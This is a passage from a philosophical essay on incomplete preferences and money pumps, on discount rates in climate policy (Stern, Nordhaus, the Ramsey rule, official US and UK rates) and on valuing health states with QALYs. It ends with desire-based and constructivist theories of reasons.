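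Gambles are less straightforward. Let B+ be life B with 7.1 for health. In a problem from Caspar Hare, a fair coin decides the result of two options:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | A+ | B+ |
| Plain | B | A |

The sweetened option seems better, since it gives the same chance of each kind of life, slightly improved. Yet if the coin lands heads, A+ isn't better than B, and if it lands tails, B+ isn't better than A. Hare thinks we should take the sweetened option anyway, but philosophers remain divided. Sen's intersection approach supports Hare, because the sweetened option has a higher expected score than the plain one on both the health-heavy weights (6.6 to 6.55) and the achievement-heavy weights (6.68 to 6.65). In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) develops a further puzzle about similar gambles and considers whether it shows that rational preferences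 must be complete.

### Money pumps

A more direct argument for completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can end up paying for nothing. Suppose a woman has a place on a training course that leads to life A. She has no preference between A and another life, B, and $10 or $20 is too little to change that. She swaps her place for one that leads to B, since B is no worse. She then pays $10 to get her original place back, since A less $10 is no worse than B.

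Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that a cautious person could avoid this loss. The first swap might leave her with A less $10 and can't get her anything she prefers to A, so she should refuse it. He then describes a series of offers in which her caution costs her money:

1. She can take A less $10, or refuse and see the next offer.
2. She can take A less $20, or refuse and see the next offer.
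3. She can take B, or refuse and see the next offer.
4. She can take B less $10, or keep A.

She knows which offers are coming and reasons backwards from the last one. At the fourth offer she might take B less $10, since she doesn't prefer A to it, so to be safe she would take B at the third. The second offer is then a choice between A less $20 and B, and she might take either. So if she refuses the first offer, she could end up with A less $20, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to A less $10. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays $10, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences.

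Elliott Thornley answers this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which disputes the claim that any sufficiently advanced AI would have to maximize expected utility. He recommends a rule of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Under this rule, the woman won't take B less $10 after refusing B, or A less $20 after refusing A less $10. She can therefore refuse the first offer safely and will end up with A or B without paying. Thornley shows that the rule never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices.

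Gustafsson replies that, as in Hammond's consistency axiom, only the options that remain should matter to the agent, not those she turned down earlier. Gustafsson's book argues that cases like the mother who has already tossed a coin for the treat aren't counterexamples, because they show only that past choices can change what the present options are worth.

Broome offers a different answer about careers. Someone who chooses law over music has also decided against any worse career in music that comes up later. She may change her mind if she disowns her earlier choice, but it would be puzzling to endorse both choices at once. Chang suggests that people can commit to one of two options on a par and so create a reason to stick with it. Both answers fit careers better than they fit a quick series of trades, where there is little to commit to.

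Gustafsson's argument is weaker against gaps in betterness than against gaps in preference. It may show that the woman should settle on a ranking before she starts trading, but she could do that by tossing a coin, and the toss wouldn't make life A better than life B. A utility function that represents betterness, like Broome's, can therefore leave the two lives unranked even if a rational chooser must rank them. The argument counts more against a function like Hammond's, which represents how people ought to decide.

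### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how people might reach decisions even if there isn't always an exchange rate between their values. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

An agent first evaluates the options by each of her values separately. This can be more complicated than reading a score off a scale. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, she has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action would further that goal. She then commensurates, which means combining these evaluations into an ordering that suits the situation, perhaps with a justification for each trade-off. Some pairs of options may stay unranked. Finally, she decides by choosing an option compatible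 with that ordering.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two ways to combine values other than a weighted sum. In a lexicographic ordering, one value has absolute priority and the others only break ties. If achievement comes first and health second, life A ranks above B, and B ranks above C because health breaks their tie. In a constrained ordering, some values have to stay within limits while others are maximized. If a life needs a score of at least 5 for relationships, only B qualifies, however much weight achievement has.

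The model is meant to describe how people decide, so it doesn't show how they should decide. Someone building a normative utility function could use its three steps but would have to justify each trade-off in the second step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A long list of comparisons would be unwieldy and give little guidance about new choices.

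They object, though, that even when people do trade one value against another, a utility function doesn't record their reasons. With the health-heavy weights, B scores 6.6 and A scores 6.5, but those totals don't show that B gains 0.5 from health and 0.8 from relationships and loses 1.2 on achievement. Keeping the scores and weights would preserve that breakdown, but not the reason for giving health a weight of 0.5. One person might choose that weight because she has young children who depend on her, and another because illness is painful. They would rank the three lives in the same order today. Once the children have grown up, only the mother has a reason to lower the weight.

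## Two cases from policy: discount rates and health states

Unlike an individual, a government has to publish its weights and apply them to everyone. Discount rates and health-state values are two much-disputed examples. Discount rates set how much future costs and benefits count, which makes a large difference to climate policy. Health-state values rate how bad it is to live with a particular illness or disability. Economists have tried to infer discount rates from market returns and health-state values from surveys, while their critics have argued for settling both by ethical reasoning.

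### The Ramsey rule

Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage decades later. To compare the two, economists use a discount rate, *r*, which is the percentage by which the value of a benefit falls for each year of delay. Many of them derive it from a model that the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey published in 1928. In the version that Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, set out, the value of the future is a weighted sum of utilities over time,

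W = ∫ e^(−δt) U(C_t) dt,

where C_t is consumption per person at time *t* and U(C_t) is the utility it brings.

The term δ, the rate of pure time preference, reduces the weight given to people's wellbeing just because it comes later. If δ is 1% a year, wellbeing in 100 years counts about 37% as much as the same wellbeing today.

The second reason for discounting is that an extra dollar does less good for someone who already has more. Economists usually assume that the benefit of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−η). If η is 1, a person who is twice as rich gets half as much from it, and if η is 2, she gets a quarter as much. When consumption grows at a rate *g*, it reaches e^(gt) times its present level after *t* years. Compared with a dollar today, a dollar at time *t* is therefore worth

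e^(−δt) × (e^(gt))^(−η) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t).

Its value falls at the rate δ + ηg, so

r = δ + ηg.

This is the Ramsey rule, in which only *g* is a forecast. Setting δ means deciding whether later people count for less, and setting η means deciding how much more a dollar matters to the poor than to the rich. Drupp and colleagues note that economists also use η to represent aversion to risk, so one number may have to represent several attitudes. Broome objects to Bernoulli's hypothesis on the ground that a person's dislike of gambles needn't show how much good money does her, and the same objection applies here.

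Uncertainty about growth is a reason to discount less, because an extra dollar would be most valuable if the future turned out to be poor. When growth varies randomly from year to year with variance σ², the rule needs a further term, which lowers the rate by ½η(η + 1)σ². With η at 2 and a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, the reduction is about 0.4 percentage points.

### Stern and Nordhaus

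In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government that called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. The Stern Review set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. With average growth of about 1.3%, its discount rate was 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ and 2 for η. With growth of 2%, his rate was 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5%.

Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's discount rate of 1.4%, and about $4,700 at 5.5%. So Stern's rate would justify spending 53 times as much to prevent the same damage.

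Most of the dispute has been about δ, but η and growth account for more of the gap. Replacing only Stern's δ with Nordhaus's lowers the $249,000 to about $63,000. Keeping Stern's δ but using Nordhaus's η and growth rate lowers it to about $18,000. Growth also changes over time. Drupp and colleagues give Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%, which his δ and η produce when growth slows to 1.5%. At that rate, the damage is worth about $12,000.

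Stern argued that the date of someone's birth has no moral importance. His δ of 0.1% reflects only the chance of human extinction, or almost 10% over a century. According to supplementary guidance from the UK government, the Review departed from the 0.5% for pure time preference in the standard British rate because climate change may irreversibly transfer wealth from the future to the present. The Review took its η from the standard British method and applied it to many possible growth paths, so 1.4% is only a summary of its discounting.

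Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, objected that Stern had ignored agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to Hume in which people may care more about those close to them. They thought this tradition probably matched public attitudes around the world and would justify a positive δ. Favouring one's own grandchildren does seem permissible, but a stranger alive today is no closer to most of us than a stranger born in 2126, so the argument gives little support to a δ that applies to everyone's wellbeing at the same yearly rate. The argument also concerns what we are permitted to do, and on Broome's approach a disaster could be just as bad in 2126 as it would be now, even if we are permitted to do less to prevent it.

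Nordhaus's main complaint in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) is that Stern's conclusions depend on combining a near-zero δ with a particular utility function. Nordhaus wanted parameters that match what people actually earn on investments and how much they save. If investments return 5.5% a year, $4,700 invested today would grow to $1 million in a century, enough to compensate people for $1 million of damage. Spending $249,000 today to prevent that damage would be a waste, because the same sum invested would grow to about $53 million.

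This argument is powerful if someone will make the investment, keep it going for a century and pay the proceeds to the people harmed. Otherwise, those people suffer the damage without receiving the $53 million. Money may also be a poor substitute for some of what they lose, such as a habitable coastline.

### Saving almost everything

Critics also said that Stern's parameters imply absurd rates of saving. The economist Partha Dasgupta imagined an economy in which capital earns 4% a year and saving is the only source of growth. By the Ramsey rule, consumption should grow at (r − δ)/η a year, which with Stern's parameters is (4 − 0.1)/1 = 3.9%. Capital has to grow at the same rate. Since income is 4% of capital, people would have to save 3.9/4, or 97.5%, of their income. Dasgupta accepted Stern's δ but thought his η was too low. Raising η to 2 lowers the saving rate to about 49%, and raising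 it to 3 lowers it to 32.5%.

The economist Brad DeLong replied that this economy has no technological progress. If inventions will make later generations richer anyway, there is much less reason to save for them. Take a standard growth model in which capital earns a third of national income and wears out at 5% a year. The best long-run savings rate is then

⅓ × (g + 5%)/(r + 5%),

which is about 33% with Stern's figures and 22% with Nordhaus's. A third of income is more than most rich countries save, but it isn't absurd.

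Nordhaus and Dasgupta used saving as evidence in different ways. Nordhaus observed that people don't behave as if Stern's parameters were right. Stern can answer that people may save too little for their descendants, just as the smoker may buy cigarettes she has good reason not to buy. Dasgupta objected that nobody could be *obliged* to save 97.5%. This is an ethical argument, so Stern couldn't dismiss it by pointing out that people may save less than they should.

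### What market returns leave open

Even if we accept that *r* should match a market return of 5.5%, we can't work out δ and η from it. With growth of 2%, many pairs fit equally well. They give the same advice until growth changes:

| δ | η | Rate if growth is 2% | Rate if growth is 0.5% | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years, at 0.5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1 | 5.5% | 4.0% | $20,000 |
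| 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | 2.5% | $85,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 5.5% | 1.45% | $237,000 |

This resembles the problem of inferring goals from behaviour, where two reward functions can fit everything an agent has done but imply different actions in a new environment.

Growth could slow, partly because of climate change. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Ramsey discounting calls for subtracting climate damages from economic growth rates*, point out that *g* in the Ramsey rule is growth in consumption, and that climate damage causes a growing gap between consumption and output. If the damage made consumption shrink, ηg would be negative, and a dollar could be worth more to future people than to us.

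More data can narrow the choice of δ and η. In *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, Newell, Pizer and Prest chose values to match evidence on both long-run interest rates and the uncertainty of economic growth, while keeping the short-term rate at a given level. When the US Environmental Protection Agency used this method in 2023 with a short-term rate of 2%, it got a δ of 0.2% and an η of 1.24, much closer to Stern's figures than to Nordhaus's. With a short-term rate of 2.5%, both were higher.

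The result depends on which market rate the economist starts from. According to Drupp and colleagues, after inflation, government bonds around the world returned an average of 1.8% a year from 1900 to 2016, and short-term government bills returned 0.8%. Shares returned considerably more, partly as a reward for risk. Whether climate policy should earn the same reward depends on whether it adds to society's risks or protects against them.

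Calling any of these choices purely descriptive raises a further difficulty. Interest rates reflect how much today's lenders and borrowers want to have money sooner, mostly within their own lives. People who will be alive in 2126 have no part in those trades. An economist can report a market rate without making an ethical judgement, but using it to weight those people's interests assumes that today's investors are entitled to set that weight.

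### What experts recommend

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues asked 627 economists who had published on discounting what rate they would recommend for public projects lasting more than a century, once risk had been dealt with separately. They analysed 197 responses, of which 185 included numbers. The recommended rates ran from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of 2.27%. The economists also gave the range of rates they would be comfortable with; 77% gave a range that included 2%, and 92% gave one that overlapped the interval from 1% to 3%. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58% of them and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%.

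The most common answer for δ was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Four-fifths of respondents thought that the discount rate should depend on both justice towards future generations and forecasts of market returns. On average, they gave justice 62% of the weight. Those who gave it all the weight tended to recommend a rate about two percentage points lower than those who considered only market forecasts.

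Most of these economists recommended a different rate from the one the simple Ramsey rule gave. Their own figures for δ, η and *g* implied 3.48% on average, well above the average recommended rate of 2.27%, and the two rates matched for only 36 people. Many mentioned uncertainty about growth as a reason for going lower. Others pointed out that natural environments may become scarcer, and so more valuable, as incomes rise.

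Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, put the same questions to 46 philosophers. Twenty-nine replied, but only 15 gave numbers, and some questions got as few as ten answers. Their mean rate was again 2.27%, their median was 2.4%, and all but one would accept 2%. Their median δ was zero. They also put more weight on justice, 78.5% on average. In the paper's model, the median views in either discipline led to policies that kept warming to 1.5°C in 2100.

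Nesje, Drupp and Freeman gave the published version of their study a more cautious title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), and they stress that the agreement hides different views about ethics. The economists mostly suggested technical improvements to the model, whereas the philosophers often rejected its utilitarian basis. One philosopher would set η at zero for wrongful harm to future generations, including climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else. On that view, the fact that future people will be rich would not excuse harming them. Because so few philosophers gave numerical answers, the matching averages are weak evidence of a shared view.

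When experts disagree about the discount rate, a government could average the present values that their rates imply. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right rate for climate change than they had assumed. Suppose that 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be correct. The damage in 100 years is then worth (249,000 + 4,700)/2, or about $127,000, the same as at a single rate of 2.1%. For damage in ten years, the same method gives a single rate of 3.2%. The single rate is lower for more distant damage because the 5.5% rate contributes almost nothing to the average at long horizons.

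Averaging the experts' answers makes sense if they differ because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. If they differ about how much unborn people matter, we are averaging ethical theories, which raises the difficulties that Riedener's work tries to resolve. Drupp and colleagues report that the right way to combine the answers depends on which kind of disagreement they reflect.

### Official rates

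Under rules from 2003, American agencies analysing regulations in 2026 have to show results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%, as *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms. According to Cordes (2026), research on cost-benefit analysis had advanced enough by 2023 to warrant a substantial update. A revision in November 2023 dropped the 7% rate and, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell summarised it, set a rate of 2% until 2079 that would then gradually fall to 1.1%. In an executive order, the White House (2025) told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 rules. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 version of the separate guidance on federal programmes.

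The rates that OMB (2026) published in March are much lower than these, from 1.1% to 2.0% after inflation. They are for comparing leases with purchases and for similar calculations, and don't apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

The 2023 change had also been controversial among specialists. According to *What OIRA peer reviewers advised regarding notable proposed updates to Circular A-4*, an account by one of the experts who reviewed the draft, most reviewers thought the new approach to discounting was ill-advised. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by contrast, defends the 2% rate and reports doubts about whether the government revoked it lawfully.

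The British government bases its discount rate on the Ramsey rule, as HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* explains. In the 2018 edition of the Green Book, its manual for appraising policies, it adds 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for the risk of catastrophe and similar upheavals, and 1 × 2% for growth, making 3.5%. This rate falls to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75, and keeps falling in steps for longer horizons, as Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) describes.

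| Source of the rate | Rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Median economist in the survey | 2% | $138,000 |
| United States, lower rate | 3% | $52,000 |
| United Kingdom, 2018 Green Book | 3.5%, declining | $51,000 |
| Nordhaus | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| United States, higher rate | 7% | $1,150 |

These choices affect the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Nesje and colleagues report that the estimate fell by a factor of seven when the first Trump administration raised the discount rate from 3% to 7%, and that New York State's estimate rose from $40 to $125 when the state used 2% instead of 3%.

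### Seven healthy years or ten in pain

Health agencies face a similar problem when they compare treatments for different conditions. One treatment might relieve back pain in thousands of people, while another keeps a few hundred people alive. To put both on one scale, many agencies use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year of full health as 1 and a year in worse health as less.

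The usual way to value a state of health is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine ten years in that state, followed by death, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. If she is indifferent between seven healthy years and ten years in the state, the state's value is 7/10, or 0.7. A treatment that raises someone from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years produces 10 × 0.2 = 2 QALYs.

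This calculation assumes that each healthy year is worth as much as the one before, as Broome did when he valued Amanda's illness at 0.5. Her gambles would have given 0.71, so the value assigned to the same state can depend heavily on how the question is asked.

Researchers can't ask people to value every disease, so they use a short description of health. The EQ-5D questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. In its original version, each has three levels, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible states. In 1993 British researchers asked about 3,000 members of the public to value a selection of these states, and the economist Paul Dolan used a statistical model to estimate the rest. With no other problems, moderate pain got a value of 0.796 and extreme pain got 0.264. The worst state got −0.594, a negative value because many people considered it worse than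 being dead.

### Patients and the public

People who live with a condition usually rate it as less bad than people who imagine it. In a 2003 review, the physician Peter Ubel and colleagues cited an early study in which the public gave life on kidney dialysis a value of 0.39 and dialysis patients gave it 0.56.

Neither set of answers always favours patients. A transplant that restores someone on dialysis to full health for ten years produces 6.1 QALYs by the public's values but only 4.4 by the patients' own. For someone who would otherwise die, ten years of dialysis produce 3.9 QALYs by the public's values and 5.6 by the patients'.

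One explanation for the gap is that healthy people don't foresee how well they would adapt. In 2005 the psychologist Jason Riis and colleagues had dialysis patients and matched healthy people record their moods repeatedly for a week, and found no significant difference in mood between the groups. The healthy group had expected dialysis to make people much less happy than it did.

Patients' experience of a condition doesn't settle whether their rating of it is right. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people with a colostomy, in which surgeons divert the bowel to a bag outside the body, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients had known life both ways, yet they rated life with a colostomy about as low as the general public did, and much lower than current patients did. They may have forgotten how well they coped, or current patients may have come to terms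 with something that remains a considerable loss. More interviews would not show which attitude should determine the value.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what the English health service should fund, relies on both patients and the public. Under its 2022 manual, patients describe their own health on the EQ-5D questionnaire, and analysts convert the descriptions into numbers using the public's values. A common defence is that the public pays for the service, which is a reason to give taxpayers a say in how the money is spent but doesn't show that they know better than patients what dialysis is like.

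### Who is healthier?

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease worldwide, uses disability weights that run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. For the first version of the study, in the 1990s, a panel of health professionals met in Geneva and answered questions about trade-offs between groups of people. For example, they judged how many blind people would need to gain a year of life to match 1,000 healthy people gaining a year. Anyone who answered 2,500 gave blindness a weight of 1 − 1,000/2,500 = 0.6, which is about the final weight.

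Critics objected to asking anyone to value the lives of blind people at a discount, and to leaving the answers to a small group of professionals. For the 2010 version of the study, Joshua Salomon and colleagues instead surveyed members of the public, nearly 14,000 in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and more than 16,000 others online. The main question described two people with different health problems and asked which of them was healthier. The more respondents agreed, the further apart the researchers placed the two conditions. Further questions online helped establish how far each condition was from full health and from death.

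The answers were similar across most of the countries, which suggests that the weights don't just reflect one culture. But the weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to 0.195, even though blind people's lives hadn't improved that much. One likely reason is that many people think a person can be blind and otherwise perfectly healthy, so a question about health measures only part of the burden of blindness.

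The wording of the descriptions also affected the weights. In 2010 complete deafness got a weight of 0.033, after people read little more than that the person couldn't hear even loud sounds. For the 2013 version, the researchers added that the person couldn't talk with others or use a phone, and that these difficulties often caused worry, depression or loneliness. The weight rose to 0.215. The longer description may be better, but to prefer it, the researchers had to decide that loneliness is part of the burden of deafness even though some deaf people aren't lonely. Dietrich and List's theorist makes the same kind of decision when choosing relevant properties, and the researchers had to make theirs before anyone answered a question.

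### Hausman's alternative

In *Valuing Health* (2015), Hausman argues that agencies should stop deriving the values of health states from people's preferences and evaluate the states directly. He reasons that how much an illness damages someone's life depends on her plans and circumstances. Losing fine finger control might end a violinist's career but barely inconvenience a radio presenter. An agency that sets one value for the whole population can't account for these differences, so it needs what Hausman calls the public value of a health state, as distinct from its value to a particular person.

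Hausman draws on liberal political philosophy to define the public value of health states. A liberal state shouldn't judge which way of life is best, but it has reason to relieve its citizens' suffering and to protect their freedom to pursue whatever aims they have. So for policy purposes, a health state is bad to the extent that it makes people suffer or limits what they can do.

This also changes what surveys are good for. Suppose a healthy man spends a few minutes deciding that ten years of severe arthritis are worth six healthy years. If he has thought carefully, he has considered how much the arthritis would hurt and what it would stop him doing. Hausman would have people examine those reasons directly and discuss how much they matter. If the man hasn't thought carefully, an agency seems to have little reason to adopt his answer. Patients' testimony is still essential, because they know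 how much arthritis hurts and which activities it rules out.

To see how this could work, suppose a group grades each health state from 0 to 3 on suffering and on limits to activity, with 3 the worst:

| Health state | Suffering | Limits on activity |
|---|---|---|
| Mild hay fever | 1 | 0 |
| Frequent severe migraine | 3 | 2 |
| Paralysed legs, no pain | 1 | 3 |
| Constant severe pain, confined to bed | 3 | 3 |

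Hay fever is the least bad of the four, since no other state has a lower grade on either scale, and constant pain in bed is the worst. Migraine and paralysis can't be ranked against each other until the group decides whether the extra suffering of migraine is worse than the extra limits of paralysis. As with a list of goods, the grades give only a partial ordering, and someone has to justify the weights that complete it. The group must also decide how far apart the states are, since a grade of 2 needn't be twice as bad as a grade of 1.

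Separating suffering from activity helps with the disagreement over dialysis. The patients' mood records are good evidence that they suffer less than healthy people expect, but not that they are free to do what they like while spending several hours at a clinic three times a week. An agency can accept the mood records and still count the lost time.

A more serious objection is that two headings may be too few. Infertility may cause no pain and prevent only one activity, but for many people it is among the worst things that could happen. Hausman could count their grief as suffering, or treat having children as an especially important activity. The second reply requires a judgement about which activities matter, which a liberal state was supposed to avoid. The grades also depend on people's circumstances. A wheelchair user can do much more in a city with lifts and ramps, so either the value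 of the same paralysis would differ between cities or the group would have to assume a typical city.

Replacing preferences with deliberation doesn't answer the disability-rights objection to QALYs either. If a year with paralysis is valued at 0.7, however that value was reached, then keeping a paralysed person alive for ten years produces seven QALYs, compared with ten for someone who can walk. In response to this objection, the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars a federally funded research institute from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for recommending treatments. Hausman holds that governments shouldn't simply choose whatever produces the most health per dollar, because fairness matters too. Policymakers can use a single number to represent how good it would be to cure paralysis while following a separate principle that forbids using that number to decide whose life to save.

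Official bodies have not adopted Hausman's method. NICE's manual asks for values based on public preferences, and the Global Burden of Disease still uses weights from public surveys. Surveys have a practical advantage, because an agency can repeat them and defend the result by pointing to thousands of answers. A deliberating group would have to defend its reasons, and two groups might reach different values. (Who should have the authority to settle such values is a separate problem.)

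### Discounting a healthy year

An agency that values health states must also decide whether a healthy year counts for less if it comes later. The Global Burden of Disease originally discounted future health at 3% a year and gave extra weight to years of young adulthood. The 2010 version dropped both, so a healthy year now counts the same whenever it occurs and however old the person is.

The UK Treasury and NICE discount future health at different rates. The Treasury's Green Book discounts most benefits at 3.5% but discounts health, measured in QALYs, at 1.5%. Under the Ramsey rule, two of the 3.5 percentage points come from ηg, which is included because an extra pound does less good for people who are richer. A year of good health doesn't obviously do people less good because they are richer, so the Green Book leaves that term out for health. NICE's manual normally uses 3.5% for both money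 and health. A healthy year gained 30 years from now therefore counts as 0.64 of a year under the Treasury's method and 0.36 under NICE's, which makes vaccines and other preventive treatments look considerably less worthwhile to NICE.

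## What could justify including a consideration

Critics who want Hausman's scheme to list infertility separately need an argument about what belongs on the list. Harsanyi doubted that any such argument could work without appealing to what the person concerned would want.

### Harsanyi's challenge

Harsanyi thinks an observer can criticise a choice only for going against the person's own informed preferences or for wronging other people. Peter chose history over mathematics. An observer who tells him that mathematics is the more valuable subject appeals to neither standard.

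Harsanyi defines a person's interests by that person's informed preferences because he thinks it would be morally unacceptable to ask a competent adult to live by our values instead of his own. He also thinks we have no rational grounds for using our values unless we can show by argument that they are a better standard, and he finds it "hard to imagine what the logical structure of such arguments could possibly be".

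The observer's argument needs a premise about what is worth doing. If Peter accepts the premise and would let it guide him, his informed preferences already reflect it. If he rejects it, she has only repeated her own opinion.

The moral reason doesn't settle how to rank the careers, because someone could rank mathematics higher for Peter and still leave the choice to him. The problem about arguments is harder to answer, but it also arises outside ethics. A creationist who dismisses all fossils won't accept an argument based on them, yet fossils are still evidence. Harsanyi needs a reason to think values differ from fossils in this respect, and whether they do depends on what reasons are.

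### A man who refuses his medicine

Peter's case is favourable to Harsanyi because both careers are worthwhile. Bernard Williams raised a harder case, in which a person needs medicine but convincingly denies any interest in preserving his health.

Suppose the man has an infection that will slowly kill him, and a week of cheap pills would cure it. He knows this. He has no religious objection, and his doctors find no sign of depression. He wants his health to fail. He has thought about this for a long time, and it conflicts with nothing else he wants. We would suspect that a real person like this was ill or in despair and might feel differently with help, but the imaginary case is useful because it removes ignorance, error and inconsistency, leaving only the question of whether he has a reason to take the pills.

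### If reasons depend on desires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes two people deciding whether to go to a restaurant. Caroline mentions its enormous onion rings, and Max mentions how hard it is to park. Each consideration influences both of them to some degree, which is some evidence that it is a reason. Desire-based theories explain this link between influence and reasons by holding that a fact gives you a reason only because of something you want or care about.

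Williams defended a theory of this kind in *Internal and external reasons*. He starts from a person's "motivational set", which includes desires, loyalties, projects and emotional reactions. A person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from that set could motivate them to do it. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle of petrol that he mistakes for gin. Besides correcting such mistakes, deliberation can show a person how to satisfy two desires one after the other, or lead them to imagine an outcome so concretely that they stop wanting it. Williams saw no sharp boundary between this sort of thinking and inspiration or conversion.

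He contrasted these internal reasons with external ones, which would apply to people whatever their motives. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If the family tradition is nevertheless a reason for him to enlist, it must be an external one. Williams argued against external reasons in four steps:

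1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist because of it.
2. Since he has no motive to enlist now, he would first have to come to believe that the tradition is a reason, and so acquire a motive.
3. He would have to acquire it by deliberating correctly. Being carried away by a rousing speech wouldn't be enough.
4. But deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could lead from those to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, he has no rational way to reach the new motive.

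Williams thinks that when we say the man has a reason to take his medicine, we usually assume that at some level he wants to be well. If he doesn't, and no deliberation would change this, he has no reason to take it, even though he needs it. A utility function based on Williams's theory would therefore rank leaving the infection untreated above curing it. Like Harsanyi's, it would represent a corrected preference, though imagination plays a larger part in the correction.

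Mark Schroeder's theory in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) is also based on desires but is further from Harsanyi's. He holds that a fact is a reason for you to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote something you desire. But he denies that the weight of the reason depends on the strength of the desire. Even a faint wish to see his niece grow up could give the man a weighty reason to recover. Whoever constructs the utility function would then need to base the weight on something other than how much he cares. Schroeder also argues that everyone has certain reasons, because any desire at all would support them. But if recovery would promote nothing the man wants, it is hard to see how the theory could give him a reason to recover.

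### If reasons don't depend on desires

Scanlon and Parfit thought a consideration can count in favour of an act whether or not the act serves anything the person wants. On their view, the man has a reason to take the pills because they would save his life and spare him months of illness.

Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays supports this view. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will be just as bad on a Tuesday, that he will be the one to suffer it, and that the days of the week are only a convention. Parfit thought the fact that the agony would fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. If Parfit is right, a preference can be informed and consistent with a person's other preferences but still go against reason.

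Scanlon replies to Williams that a person can fail to see a reason without being irrational. They may deliberate well from their own motives and still overlook something that matters. John McDowell argued in 1995 that people can also come to see a reason through upbringing or conversion, without deliberating from their old motives.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first seemed. Williams would call people cruel, selfish or imprudent even when they have no motive to act otherwise, and objected only to calling them irrational. He also accepted that people who talk of external reasons sometimes mean little more than that things would be better if the person acted differently. So someone could accept Williams's theory of reasons and still rank recovery above decline, using a utility function that represents betterness, as Broome's does.

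Owen's case shows the main danger of giving up the connection with desire, which is that a utility function could then include something the person wouldn't want and has no reason to value. His family is as sure that honour gives him a reason to enlist as we are that survival gives the sick man a reason to take his pills. Scanlon and Parfit could say that the family is wrong about honour, but their general account of reasons doesn't show why. Harsanyi similarly asked Griffin how we could recognise value that doesn't depend on people's attitudes, and why it should guide us.

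### If reasons are constructed

Constructivists offer a third answer. They hold that normative truths depend on what rational agents would accept under certain conditions, and don't exist independently for those agents to discover. A well-known model is Rawls's theory of justice, in which the principles of justice are those that free and equal citizens would agree to if they didn't know who they were or what they cared about (*Constructivism in Metaethics*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

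Sharon Street applies this approach to reasons in general. She thinks a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's values and the facts. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* argues that Parfit's example is less convincing once we fill in the details. The man's preferences might change at midnight, so that every Tuesday he regrets what he arranged the day before. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticises Street, describes how his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. He would hardly be an example of coherent values. If he is coherent, Street thinks he is so unlike us that we can't be confident he is making a mistake.

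On Street's view, the man with the infection has no reason to take his pills if his wish for his health to fail really fits with all his other values. Williams's theory gives the same answer.

Christine Korsgaard reaches a different answer, because she thinks that anyone who values anything must also value humanity, her term for the capacity for rational choice, whether or not he realises it. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. When someone decides that an aim is worth pursuing, he gives it value by choosing it, so he must also value his capacity to choose. Other people have the same capacity, so he must value it in them too. She concludes that a member of the Mafia can't justify how he lives, however loyal he is to his role. The same argument seems to apply to the sick man, because in choosing to let his health fail he relies on a capacity that the infection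 will destroy.

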